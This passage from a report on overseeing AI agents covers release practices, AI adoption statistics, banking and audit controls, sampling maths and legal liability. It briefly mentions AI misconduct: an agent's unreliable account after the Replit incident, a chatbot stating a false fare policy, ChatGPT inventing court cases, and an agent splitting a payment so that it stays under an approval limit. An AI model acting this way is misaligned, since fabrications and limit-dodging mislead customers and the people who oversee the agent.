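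Some faults appear too late for a canary release to catch. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) cites a study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor. The projects sped up only briefly, but a 30% rise in warnings from code analysers and a 41% rise in code complexity persisted. *Not All Agents Are Equal*, however, found that none of the five agents' changes needed measurably more follow-up work, relative to their size, than people's did in the 90 days after a merge. That may still be too short a period to show the extra work caused by code that is hard to maintain.

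### Records of origin and incident reviews

A record of origin shows which agent and version made a change, who asked for it and which checks it passed. When one change fails, the team can use the record to find and pause other changes from the same source. Meta could not apply its 60-day rule without such records.

Osmani's advice to ignore the author is sound if it means that a person's payment code deserves as much care as an agent's. But who wrote a change can be evidence of its risk. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, developers reverted Codex's changes less often than people's and Devin's more often. The agents may have been doing different kinds of tasks, and the data end in July 2025, so a company should rely on its own recent figures.

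Outsiders often have trouble telling afterwards whether an agent did the work. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) had to combine several methods to identify agents' work. A company can record that an agent is doing the work when the agent starts. Osmani would also attach the agent's account of what it was trying to do and which options it rejected. That could save the reviewer time, though the account may repeat the agent's misunderstanding.

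After an incident, many software teams hold a blame-free review, in which people explain what they knew and did without being punished for honest mistakes. The purpose is to find and fix what made the mistake easy to make. A manager may still have to explain why the conditions were poor. If an agent made the change that caused the incident, reviewers depend even more on records, because the agent's explanation is weak evidence, as in the Replit case.

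Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* sets a threshold for such reviews. An error budget is the amount of failure allowed for a service over a period. If a single incident uses more than 20% of a four-week budget, the team must hold a review and give at least one fix top priority. A service with a million requests a day and a target of 99.9% success is allowed 28,000 failures in four weeks, so an incident with more than 5,600 requires a review. The fault described above, with 20,000 failures in a day, would require one. If it were stopped at 8 failures, the policy would not require a review, although the team could learn just as much from it. The refund error would use none of the budget, because every request succeeded. A team that relies on agents should therefore also review some near misses, and any error in money or advice that a customer reports.

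### What happened as teams adopted AI

The largest studies find that AI adoption is associated with more output and more problems after release, but they come from companies with a commercial interest. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025), in *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. Greater use of AI was associated with faster delivery and better code, but also with less stable releases. Instability was the second-largest of the ten effects, according to DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026). Google, which sells AI tools, expects the instability to be temporary, but the survey doesn't establish that.

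DORA also offers a cost calculator, which uses the change failure rate. RedMonk (2025), a firm of industry analysts, defines this rate as failed releases divided by all releases. In the example, a company goes from 50 releases a year with 5% failing to 56 with 6% failing. Each failure causes four hours of downtime at $100,000 an hour, so the annual cost rises from $1 million to $1.344 million. The rise from 5% to 6% is an assumption, so the $344,000 difference is not a measured loss from AI, though it is sometimes quoted as one.

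Staged release could lower that total. If the company caught half of those failures while they affected only 5% of users, and the cost fell in proportion, the same calculation would give about $706,000, less than the total before it adopted AI.

Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, used records instead of a survey. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers 22,000 developers and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use:

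| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per developer | +16.2% |
| Monthly incidents | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |

The incident figures are inconsistent. If incidents rose by 58% and incidents per pull request more than tripled, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half (1.579 ÷ 3.427 = 0.46), but developers merged more of them. The two figures may come from different groups of companies, or a few teams that started with almost no incidents may have raised the average. With 58% more incidents and 16% more pull requests, incidents per pull request would rise by about 36%, which is still bad but much less than a tripling.

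The 31% in the last row is a relative increase, not the share of pull requests that went unreviewed. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests, so the study is mainly about people who write code with AI. Other changes at these companies over the two years could also have affected the results.

Survey respondents report much less of a slowdown in reviews than Faros recorded. In LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026), 29% of respondents said reviews take longer with AI, 24% said they take less time and 47% saw no change. Faros's measure probably includes waiting between comments, which reviewers may not count as work.

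Newer data are more encouraging. CircleCI, which sells a service for building and testing code, analysed more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports that success rates on main branches have recovered from a five-year low and that teams repair failures faster. These runs happen before release, so they don't show whether live incidents have fallen. The flat revert rate that He and colleagues found at one company also suggests that more AI-written code doesn't have to mean more failures.

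DORA and Faros disagree about whether good engineering practices protect a team. DORA describes AI as an amplifier that helps well-run organisations and makes the problems of others worse. Faros found that quality deteriorated at well-run organisations too. Both could be right, because a careful team whose incidents rose from 2 a month to 3 would still be better off than one whose incidents rose from 10 to 16. Incident counts also leave out how many customers each incident affected, which staged release should reduce.

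### Do the checks give back the speed?

The main objection to these practices is that each one slows down work that agents were supposed to speed up. Faros argues that stricter review treats the symptom, and that companies should give agents better context and standards so that fewer mistakes reach a reviewer. In *AI is an Amplifier* (2026), Nathen Harvey of DORA also wants engineering leaders to move beyond bottlenecks such as code review. There is some evidence of a slowdown. Among LeadDev's respondents who still require a person to review every line of AI-written code, 38% spend more time on review than before.

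In a survey by Atlassian, which sells project management software, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Time spent checking AI's work may be part of the reason, but the survey doesn't separate it from other causes.

The practices differ a lot in how much time and effort they take. A narrower access token takes some effort to set up and then delays nothing. A canary may delay the full release by an hour but takes little staff time. Human review takes the most, and even Faros, which wants every pull request to pass some gate, reserves people for high-risk systems. For the refund change, the shop's rule would take 80 minutes of two people's time. Finding and correcting a month of wrong refunds would almost certainly take longer.

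## What do finance and auditing offer?

Banks and auditors have long had to check more transactions than anyone could read, and several of their methods suit AI agents. One person prepares a payment and another approves it, and the same separation works for an agent's payments. Checking a random sample of an agent's work can put an upper bound on its error rate. These methods are much weaker when nobody can say what the right output would have been. Financial supervisors are still working out how to apply them. US regulators revised their guidance on banks' models in April 2026 but left agents out. Singapore's new guidelines include agents but don't take effect until October 2027.

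### One person prepares, another approves

Separation of duties means that no one person controls every step of a transaction. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* tells managers to assign different people to authorise a transaction, record it, review it and handle the money or goods. Banks often use a form called maker-checker, in which one employee (the maker) enters a payment and another (the checker) must approve it before the bank sends it. The software rejects an approval from the user who entered the payment.

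The rule guards mainly against fraud. A clerk who can both add and pay suppliers can invent one and send it money. If the clerk needs a colleague's approval, they have to deceive or recruit that colleague. The bank also gets another chance to catch an honest mistake.

An agent that pays a company's bills needs similar limits. If it can both change a supplier's bank details and release payments, a fraudster who emails a convincing notice of new bank details has to fool only the agent. The company could instead let the agent propose the change and have an employee confirm it by phoning the supplier on a number already on file, so that the check doesn't rely on the email.

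Payment software can fail to enforce the rule because it identifies user accounts, not people. An employee can ask an agent to enter a payment under the agent's own account, then approve the payment themselves. The software records two users, but the same person requested and approved the payment. GitHub's rule for its Copilot agent avoids this problem by not counting the requester's approval. A company also has to check who controls the agents, because an engineer who can edit the instructions of both the agent that prepares payments and the agent that approves them controls both steps.

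Extra approvers add little if they all misunderstand the same thing. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders to Revlon, a cosmetics company, and sent them nearly $900 million. A maker, a checker and a senior approver had all handled the payment. A federal court found that all three thought changing one setting in the payment software would keep the loan's principal inside the bank, when they needed to change three settings. A program that compared the total leaving the bank with the interest due would have caught the mistake. Two agents built on the same model could also share a misunderstanding.

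### The business, the risk function and internal audit

Large financial firms also divide responsibility between departments. The Institute of Internal Auditors describes the usual arrangement in its *Three Lines Model* (2020). The managers who run a business are responsible for its risks. Specialists in risk and compliance advise them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors examine the work of both groups and report to the board, so that neither group can keep bad news from it.

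At the online shop, the payments team would run the refund agent and check its refunds. A risk manager would set the agent's limits and could refuse to let it start. Months later, an internal auditor would pick some refunds and find out whether the payments team had checked them. The auditor shouldn't help design the check, because she would later be judging her own work. A shop with ten employees can't staff all this, but it could ask an outside accountant to do the auditor's part once a year.

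These departments can also slow down work. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), an account of three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025, reports that cautious risk functions may be delaying AI projects. Participants disagreed about whether so much caution was right. It came partly from a wish to show supervisors that the firm had complied in full, and partly from a shortage of people who understand AI. The shortage is more worrying, because a risk manager who doesn't understand an agent can delay it without making it safer.

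### Challenging a bank's models

A bank may use a statistical model to estimate how likely borrowers are to default. If the model is wrong, the bank may lend to people who can't repay, so banks have someone other than the model's builders examine it. US regulators explained how in their *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get the model changed. The regulators thought effective challenge depended on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence.

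People who validate a model check whether its design makes sense, monitor its performance, and compare its predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default and 6% did, they would want to know why.

Validation tests the model, not each decision the bank bases on it. The equivalent for an agent is testing the configured agent before launch, which can't replace a check on an unusual refund. But effective challenge is also a good standard for someone who reviews individual outputs. The second developer at the shop had the influence and competence needed for it, but lacked the information.

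#### The American revision

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 guidance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists SR 11-7 among the documents they withdrew. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the new guidance, keeps validation and monitoring among the principles but does not use the phrase "effective challenge". The new guidance excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators won't criticise a bank for not following it.

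Banks can still apply the old method to their agents, and many probably will, since they have relied on it for years. But the regulators don't ask them to in their model guidance. In April the regulators planned to seek comments on how banks use AI, including agents.

In November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents. It calls them "super intelligence", a term that a recent executive order adopted in place of "AI". The framework suggests that banks could strengthen their controls as the possible consequences of failure grow, however advanced the technology is. A basic rule-following agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

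Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes two kinds of human control in the framework. A human in the loop approves an output before the bank uses it. A human on the loop monitors the agent and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Only a human in the loop guarantees a check before release. The choice between them may depend on an action's possible consequences, whether the bank can reverse it, and how many actions the agent takes. The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm.

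The OCC's framework does not bind banks. The OCC does not even expect them to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Bankers will probably read it closely anyway, because it shows what an examiner may ask. State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own examination questions, document lists and risk tiers in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

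The OCC used AI to help prepare its framework, and a footnote says that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. That is more than many organisations disclose. An auditor would also want to know who that person was and what they checked the text against.

#### Britain and Singapore

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, still has a close equivalent of the 2011 guidance. *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) applies its detailed principles, known as SS1/23, only to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, but the PRA expects other banks to manage the risks of their models too. Unlike the Americans, the PRA has recently widened what the principles cover. Since April 2026, banks within their scope must also apply them to models used in stress tests, which estimate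 how a bank would cope with a crisis (Lagan, *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*).

The principles cover AI models. In October 2025 the PRA discussed them with 21 firms, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025). The PRA's slides for the meetings, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), describe some firms whose records contradicted their policies. For example, a firm's policy might rate every AI model as at least medium complexity while its list of models rated some as low. A firm that makes this mistake could give a risky model too little attention without anyone deciding to.

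The PRA also warned that checking a model's performance every six months may be too infrequent if the model keeps changing. It suggested adding up small changes, because a model can drift a long way through changes that each seem too minor to review. The same could happen to the shop's refund agent if someone made ten one-sentence edits to its instructions in a month. The PRA also suggested measurable triggers for revalidating a model, an approved fallback, and a switch to turn the model off. The shop could, for example, retest its agent after every third edit and hand refunds back to staff if the agent did badly.

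Singapore's guidelines have a wider scope. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued them on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the guidelines cover agents. The parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle apply from October 2028. MAS plans to ask firms in 2027 what further guidance they need on agents.

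Draft guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) would have required independent validation of high-risk AI, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth*. In the draft, MAS also expected the people who supervise AI to have real authority and technical understanding, and to guard against automation bias. Under the final guidelines, a bank that buys an agent remains accountable for it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

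| Document | Who it is for | Does it cover agents? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model guidance, April 2026 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | No | None; departures bring no criticism |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | The OCC's examiners | Yes | Sets no expectations for banks |
| PRA principles, 2023 | Banks that use their own models to set capital | It covers AI models but has no separate rules for agents | Supervisory expectations |
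| MAS guidelines, October 2026 | All financial institutions in Singapore | Yes | Supervisory expectations from 2027 and 2028 |

### How financial firms check agents

Financial firms have published few details of how they check agents' work, and some of the best evidence comes from meetings where they spoke anonymously. At the Bank of England's roundtables, several participants said that traditional validation could not continue in its present form as agents spread. Such validation relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, which is no longer practical for the most complex models. These participants wanted more testing and monitoring of results, with limits on what a system can do. They also doubted that keeping a human in the loop would remain workable.

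These firms would benefit from lighter validation, but they have a point, since nobody can trace a large language model's reasoning the way an analyst traces a formula. Testing the results, though, requires someone who knows what the right results are.

The consulting firm Oliver Wyman (2025) held a discussion with heads of model risk from ten banks and building societies, and reported gaps in how they list, monitor and validate AI models. A bank can't check the work of an agent that isn't on its list. Oliver Wyman sells advice on such problems, but the PRA has also observed inaccurate lists.

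The most specific proposal for agents comes from Singapore. In July 2026, MAS and a group of financial and technology firms published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). The white paper sets out how a firm authorises an agent's actions, when a human steps in, and what the firm records at each decision. According to the law firm Allen & Gledhill's article of the same title, MAS reports that firms have applied the white paper's safeguards to payments and corporate cash management. In these uses, agents carry out routine transactions within limits that people set in advance.

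Banks have long limited how much an employee can approve alone. A branch manager might approve loans of up to £50,000 and send larger ones to head office. Similarly, a firm might let an agent pay known suppliers up to £5,000 without asking. The firm would also need to limit the total, because the agent could otherwise pay a £20,000 bill in four instalments, even without meaning to evade the rule.

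In December 2025, FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, listed risks of AI agents, including agents that act without human validation and approval, agents that exceed their authority, and reasoning with too many steps for anyone to audit. *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Debevoise, adds that FINRA described logging prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model a firm used and when, and having people regularly review outputs for errors. FINRA's next report, in December 2026, urges firms to tighten their controls on AI, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026).

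Practice may be well behind the guidance. Shaw (2026) reports in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that few financial advisory firms have clear policies on human oversight of AI. In June 2025, Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, found that the six largest audit firms did little to formally measure how automated tools, including AI, affected audit quality.

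### Evidence that a check took place

Auditors test whether a company's checks work instead of relying on its written policies alone. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers of companies listed in the United States must assess their internal control over financial reporting, meaning the procedures that keep their accounts accurate. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on it. Under the auditing standard, AS 2201, the auditor must test whether each important control would prevent or detect errors if people carried it out properly, and whether they did so with the necessary authority and competence.

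The review of the shop's refund change would fail the test of design. The second developer followed the procedure, but it gave her no way to notice that the code broke the finance team's policy. If the shop fixed this by requiring someone in finance to approve every change to refund code, an auditor would choose perhaps 25 changes and check whether each was approved before release. Asking staff whether they did the check isn't enough under the standard, so the auditor also has to inspect records, watch the work or repeat the check herself.

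A click on "approve" is also weak evidence that someone reviewed the change. If the person in finance attached her worked examples, the auditor could compare them with the new code's refunds in a few minutes. Attaching them would add a little time to each change, but it would also make it harder to approve a change without looking.

Auditors would have to test an AI reviewer repeatedly, unlike an ordinary automated control. They can test an ordinary control once and rely on it in later years, as long as they confirm that nobody has changed it and that the company controls access to the program. For example, a rule that blocks any refund over £100 will work the same way until someone changes it. An AI reviewer may judge the same proposed change differently on two occasions, and its supplier may replace the underlying model, so one successful test is much weaker evidence that it will keep working.

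Auditors also assess weaknesses before they cause harm. Under AS 2201, a company has a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that its controls would miss a significant error in the accounts, even if none has happened. A deployer could judge its agents the same way. By that standard, Railway, the hosting company, would have treated instant deletion by programs as a serious weakness before any customer lost a database.

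### What a clean sample shows

Auditors rarely examine every transaction. They check a random sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. Suppose the shop's refund agent has made thousands of refunds, and an auditor checks 59 of them and finds no errors. If 5% of the refunds were wrong, each one she picked would have a 95% chance of being right, and the chance that all 59 were right would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. She can therefore rule out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. With 58 refunds the chance would be 5.1%, just over the 5% limit for that level of confidence.

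In general, a clean sample of n outputs rules out an error rate of p or more at 95% confidence when

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This calculation assumes that the auditor notices every error she looks at. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed only 39% of silent defects. If a reviewer catches 40% of errors and 5% of outputs are wrong, she will find an error in only 2% of the outputs she examines (0.4 × 0.05). The shop has to replace p with 0.4 × p, and the samples get much larger:

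| Error rate to rule out | Clean sample needed if the reviewer catches every error | If she catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 748 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 | 74,892 |

At five minutes each, checking 149 refunds would take about twelve and a half hours, which is manageable if the agent makes thousands of refunds a month. But the 40% catch rate is an average, and some errors are much harder to spot. In the same experiment, only one person in twelve fixed the timetable defect. If all the agent's errors were that hard to spot, the shop would need 718 clean refunds to rule out an error rate of 5%. Giving the reviewer the policy and some worked examples may well save more time than it takes, because a higher catch rate allows a smaller sample.

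Even if the agent gets only 1% of refunds wrong, a sample of 59 will still contain at least one error 45% of the time. The auditor could plan for this by choosing 93 refunds and allowing one error, which gives the same 5% limit if she catches every error. She has to decide this in advance, because extending the sample only after finding an error gives a bad agent a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

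The sample must come from a complete list. If the agent makes some refunds through a tool that doesn't write to the log, a random sample from the log will never include them. Auditors therefore check first that the list is complete, for example by comparing its total with the money that left the bank account.

#### Why samples go out of date

A sample is a reliable guide only to the version of the agent that produced it, because a new model, instruction or tool can change the error rate. Suppose the shop checks 20 refunds from each of three versions of its agent and finds no errors. Together, the 60 refunds rule out an average error rate of 5% across the versions. But the shop has only 20 refunds from the version now in use, and those rule out error rates of about 14% or more, not lower ones.

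A shop that edits its agent's instructions every week would need a full sample every week to keep the 5% limit. It could save work by grouping its edits into one release a month. It should also take a new sample when the customers change, even if the agent hasn't. An agent that handles ordinary returns well may do badly in January, when people return gifts they didn't pay for.

FINRA's advice to record which version of a model produced each output is useful here. Without that record, the shop can't tell which refunds came from the same version. The supplier also has to tell the shop about updates, because otherwise the shop may keep relying on a sample from a model it no longer uses.

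#### Rare and serious errors

Random sampling is a poor way to catch errors that are rare but very expensive. Suppose one payment in 10,000 goes wrong and costs £50,000. A sample of 299 payments has only a 3% chance of including one. The shop could check 299 payments, find no errors, and truthfully report an error rate below 1%, while losing an average of £5 per payment.

Auditors deal with this partly by examining all the largest transactions and partly by giving each pound, rather than each payment, an equal chance of selection. If an agent pays out £500,000 and the auditor selects every £5,000th pound from a random starting point, she makes 100 selections. A £50 payment has a 1% chance of being selected, while any payment of £5,000 or more is certain to be. This works because the size of a payment is a fair guide to the damage it can do. Emails have no comparable measure. A two-line reply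 that promises a customer something the shop can't deliver looks much like one that confirms a delivery date. For actions like these, limiting what the agent can do or requiring approval before each one protects the shop better than a larger sample.

### What an outside opinion covers

A company that buys an agent may want an independent opinion on it. Accountants call this assurance, and they usually follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for opinions about things other than past financial accounts. The accountant compares a subject, such as a company's controls, with stated criteria. To give reasonable assurance, she gathers enough evidence to say that the subject meets the criteria. Limited assurance involves less work, and she reports only that she found nothing to suggest the subject fails them. A buyer who sees the word "assured" should find out which kind the accountant gave.

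In a SOC 2 report, American accountants assess the controls of a company that provides services to others, such as a software supplier. The report always covers security. The supplier chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity" (whether the system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

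ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and division of responsibilities. A certifying company audits the organisation and issues a certificate for a stated part of the organisation's business.

| | What the examiner looks at | What the shop still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| ISAE 3000 opinion | Whatever subject and criteria the engagement sets | Anything outside those criteria |
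| SOC 2 report on security | The supplier's protection of its systems | Whether the agent calculates refunds correctly |
| SOC 2 report with processing integrity | Controls over the supplier's processing | Whether the shop gave the agent the right policy |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the supplier manages AI | Whether any particular model or output is good |

A supplier of customer service agents could have an accurate SOC 2 report and a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if its agent refunded £70 for every £64 coat. A SOC 2 report may also leave out the supplier's own suppliers, which could include the company that developed the model. It may list controls that the customer has to operate, and a shop that doesn't read that list could fail to carry out a check it is responsible for.

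An accountant could give a more useful opinion under ISAE 3000 by testing a random sample of the agent's refunds against the shop's policy. That opinion would apply to one shop and one version of the agent, so it would cost far more per customer than a general report and go out of date sooner. Buyers will probably keep asking for the general reports, which at least show that an outsider has looked at the supplier's security and management.

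### When the client pays the auditor

An audited company usually chooses and pays its auditor, who may lose the work after an unwelcome opinion. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from its audit of the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then gave responsibility for hiring a listed company's auditor to a committee of the board instead of the managers. It also barred auditors from selling those clients many kinds of consulting and made them replace the partner in charge every five years. Accountants who write SOC 2 reports must follow their profession's independence rules, but these requirements of the Act apply only to audits of listed companies' accounts.

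The best evidence that it matters who pays an auditor comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

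The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from payment alone. Pollution is also easier to measure again than the quality of an agent's work, so a lenient auditor of agents has less reason to fear being caught. Large customers could reduce the problem by choosing the auditor jointly and making the supplier pay into a fund. They could also ask another accountant to recheck part of the sample.

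A company's own reviewers have a weaker version of the same conflict of interest. An engineer whose bonus depends on how many changes her team releases has a reason to approve them, which is why the 2011 guidance counted incentives as part of effective challenge.

### How agents' work differs from a ledger

Financial controls work partly because transactions leave standard records and many accounting questions have a right answer. If a company's ledger shows £10,000 in the bank, an auditor can ask the bank. The bank's reply doesn't depend on the company's records or the honesty of the company's staff.

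Some agents' work is very similar to the work that finance teams and auditors check. Anyone with the finance team's policy can calculate that the coat's refund should be £64, and the payment leaves a record outside the agent's control. Maker-checker, sampling and tests of controls should transfer well to refunds, invoices and updates to customers' addresses. Code is harder to check, because a change can meet its written requirements and still cause trouble in another part of the system a month later.

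A report on whether the shop should open a branch in Leeds can't be checked against a right answer. ISAE 3000 addresses this by requiring suitable criteria, which must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. An accountant who can't find any should decline to give an opinion. "The report is persuasive" would not be suitable, because two careful readers could disagree about it. A suitable criterion would be that every figure matches its source, although a report could meet it and still make the wrong recommendation.

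Auditors do have some experience with uncertain answers. A bank has to estimate how many of its loans will fail, and nobody knows the true figure when the auditor signs the accounts. The auditor tests the data and assumptions, or makes her own estimate and checks whether the bank's is reasonably close. A manager could check the Leeds report in a similar way, by asking a colleague to estimate the branch's sales before seeing the agent's figure. That takes more effort than reading the report, but it gives the manager an independent estimate to compare with the agent's.

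Auditors also ignore errors that are too small to matter to a company's investors. If the shop has sales of £50 million a year, its auditor might ignore errors below about £250,000. A thousand refund errors of £6 come to only £6,000, so the accounts could pass the audit even though a thousand customers had received the wrong refund. A deployer that borrows an auditor's methods therefore needs its own threshold for important errors, based on the harm to each person the agent deals with.

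## Who answers to customers, courts and regulators?

A company that uses an agent usually answers to its customers for what the agent tells them or does to them, even if it bought the agent from someone else. Few laws require anyone to check the agent's output before release, and most only determine who bears the loss afterwards. Lawyers are the clearest exception, because courts expect them to check every document they sign.

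### What a company's AI tells its customers

After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*. Air Canada had no such policy and refused to pay. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, awarded him $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

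Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was just part of the airline's website (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. According to Business Law Today, the tribunal did not expect customers to check one page against another.

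The airline lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal did not require anyone to read each answer before it was sent. A company that had tested its chatbot on fare questions and corrected the errors would have a better defence under this standard. The decision does not bind other courts, but few are likely to accept that a chatbot is responsible for its own answers.

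A German court in Kiel reached a similar result two weeks later. A business information website used software to match official notices to companies and wrongly reported that one firm faced removal from the commercial register for lack of assets. The operator said that no person had been involved, but the court held it responsible because it had chosen to publish information this way.

Warnings about errors can help a model's developer defend itself in court. In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had told a journalist that someone had accused Walters of embezzlement. The journalist doubted the claim, checked it and did not publish it. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. Someone who asks an airline about its own fares has much more reason to trust the answer than the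 journalist had.

The customer who received £10 for her scarf instead of £16 might not need to prove negligence. If the discount policy is part of the shop's terms of sale, the shop owes her the other £6.

### Lawyers who sign without checking

Under Rule 11, which is much older than generative AI, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal arguments. The rule requires a check before release and makes a named person responsible for it.

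In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by the decisions when others questioned them. The judge did not object to lawyers using AI for help. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a motion filed in Wyoming cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. The judge fined the lawyer who drafted it $3,000 and removed him from the case. The judge also fined two colleagues $1,000 each, because their signatures were on the motion and they had not checked it. They were in much the same position as a reviewer who approves an agent's change without reading it.

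A California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) for a brief in which almost every quotation from earlier cases was false. It refused to make him pay his opponents' legal costs, partly because they had not noticed the fabrications either. Sullivan & Cromwell's opponents did find the firm's errors, but courts can't rely on opposing lawyers to catch such mistakes.

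The rule suits court filings well because a lawyer signs a limited number of them and can look up every case cited. Nobody could personally vouch in the same way for each of the thousands of replies that an AI customer service agent sends in a day.

### What European law requires of people overseeing AI

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general law on human oversight, but it rarely requires anyone to approve individual outputs. Its oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and to AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. These duties probably wouldn't cover the shop's refund and coding agents.

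*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable those people to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. A deployer could meet these requirements by having someone watch the system and intervene when necessary, even if that person approves nothing in advance.

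The one real check before release applies to systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. A stadium lawfully using such a system could not turn away a supposedly banned fan because of an unconfirmed match. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where they consider two checks disproportionate. The two people may also make the same mistake if they compare the same blurred photographs.

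The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers their own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers most of what a reviewer needs, but it includes time only if "support" does. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. When a high-risk system of the kind that screens applicants helps make a decision about someone, the deployer must tell that person.

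These duties do not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them were due to apply, and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. For AI in regulated products, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the date as 2 August 2028.

EU data protection law already restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where the law allows such a decision, the person affected can often demand that a human review it. The EU's highest court held in 2023 that a credit agency's automated score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so a lender can't necessarily avoid the rules by having an employee click "approve". However, the right to a human review usually helps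 only people who ask for it, and only after the decision has been made.

#### When several companies supply one agent

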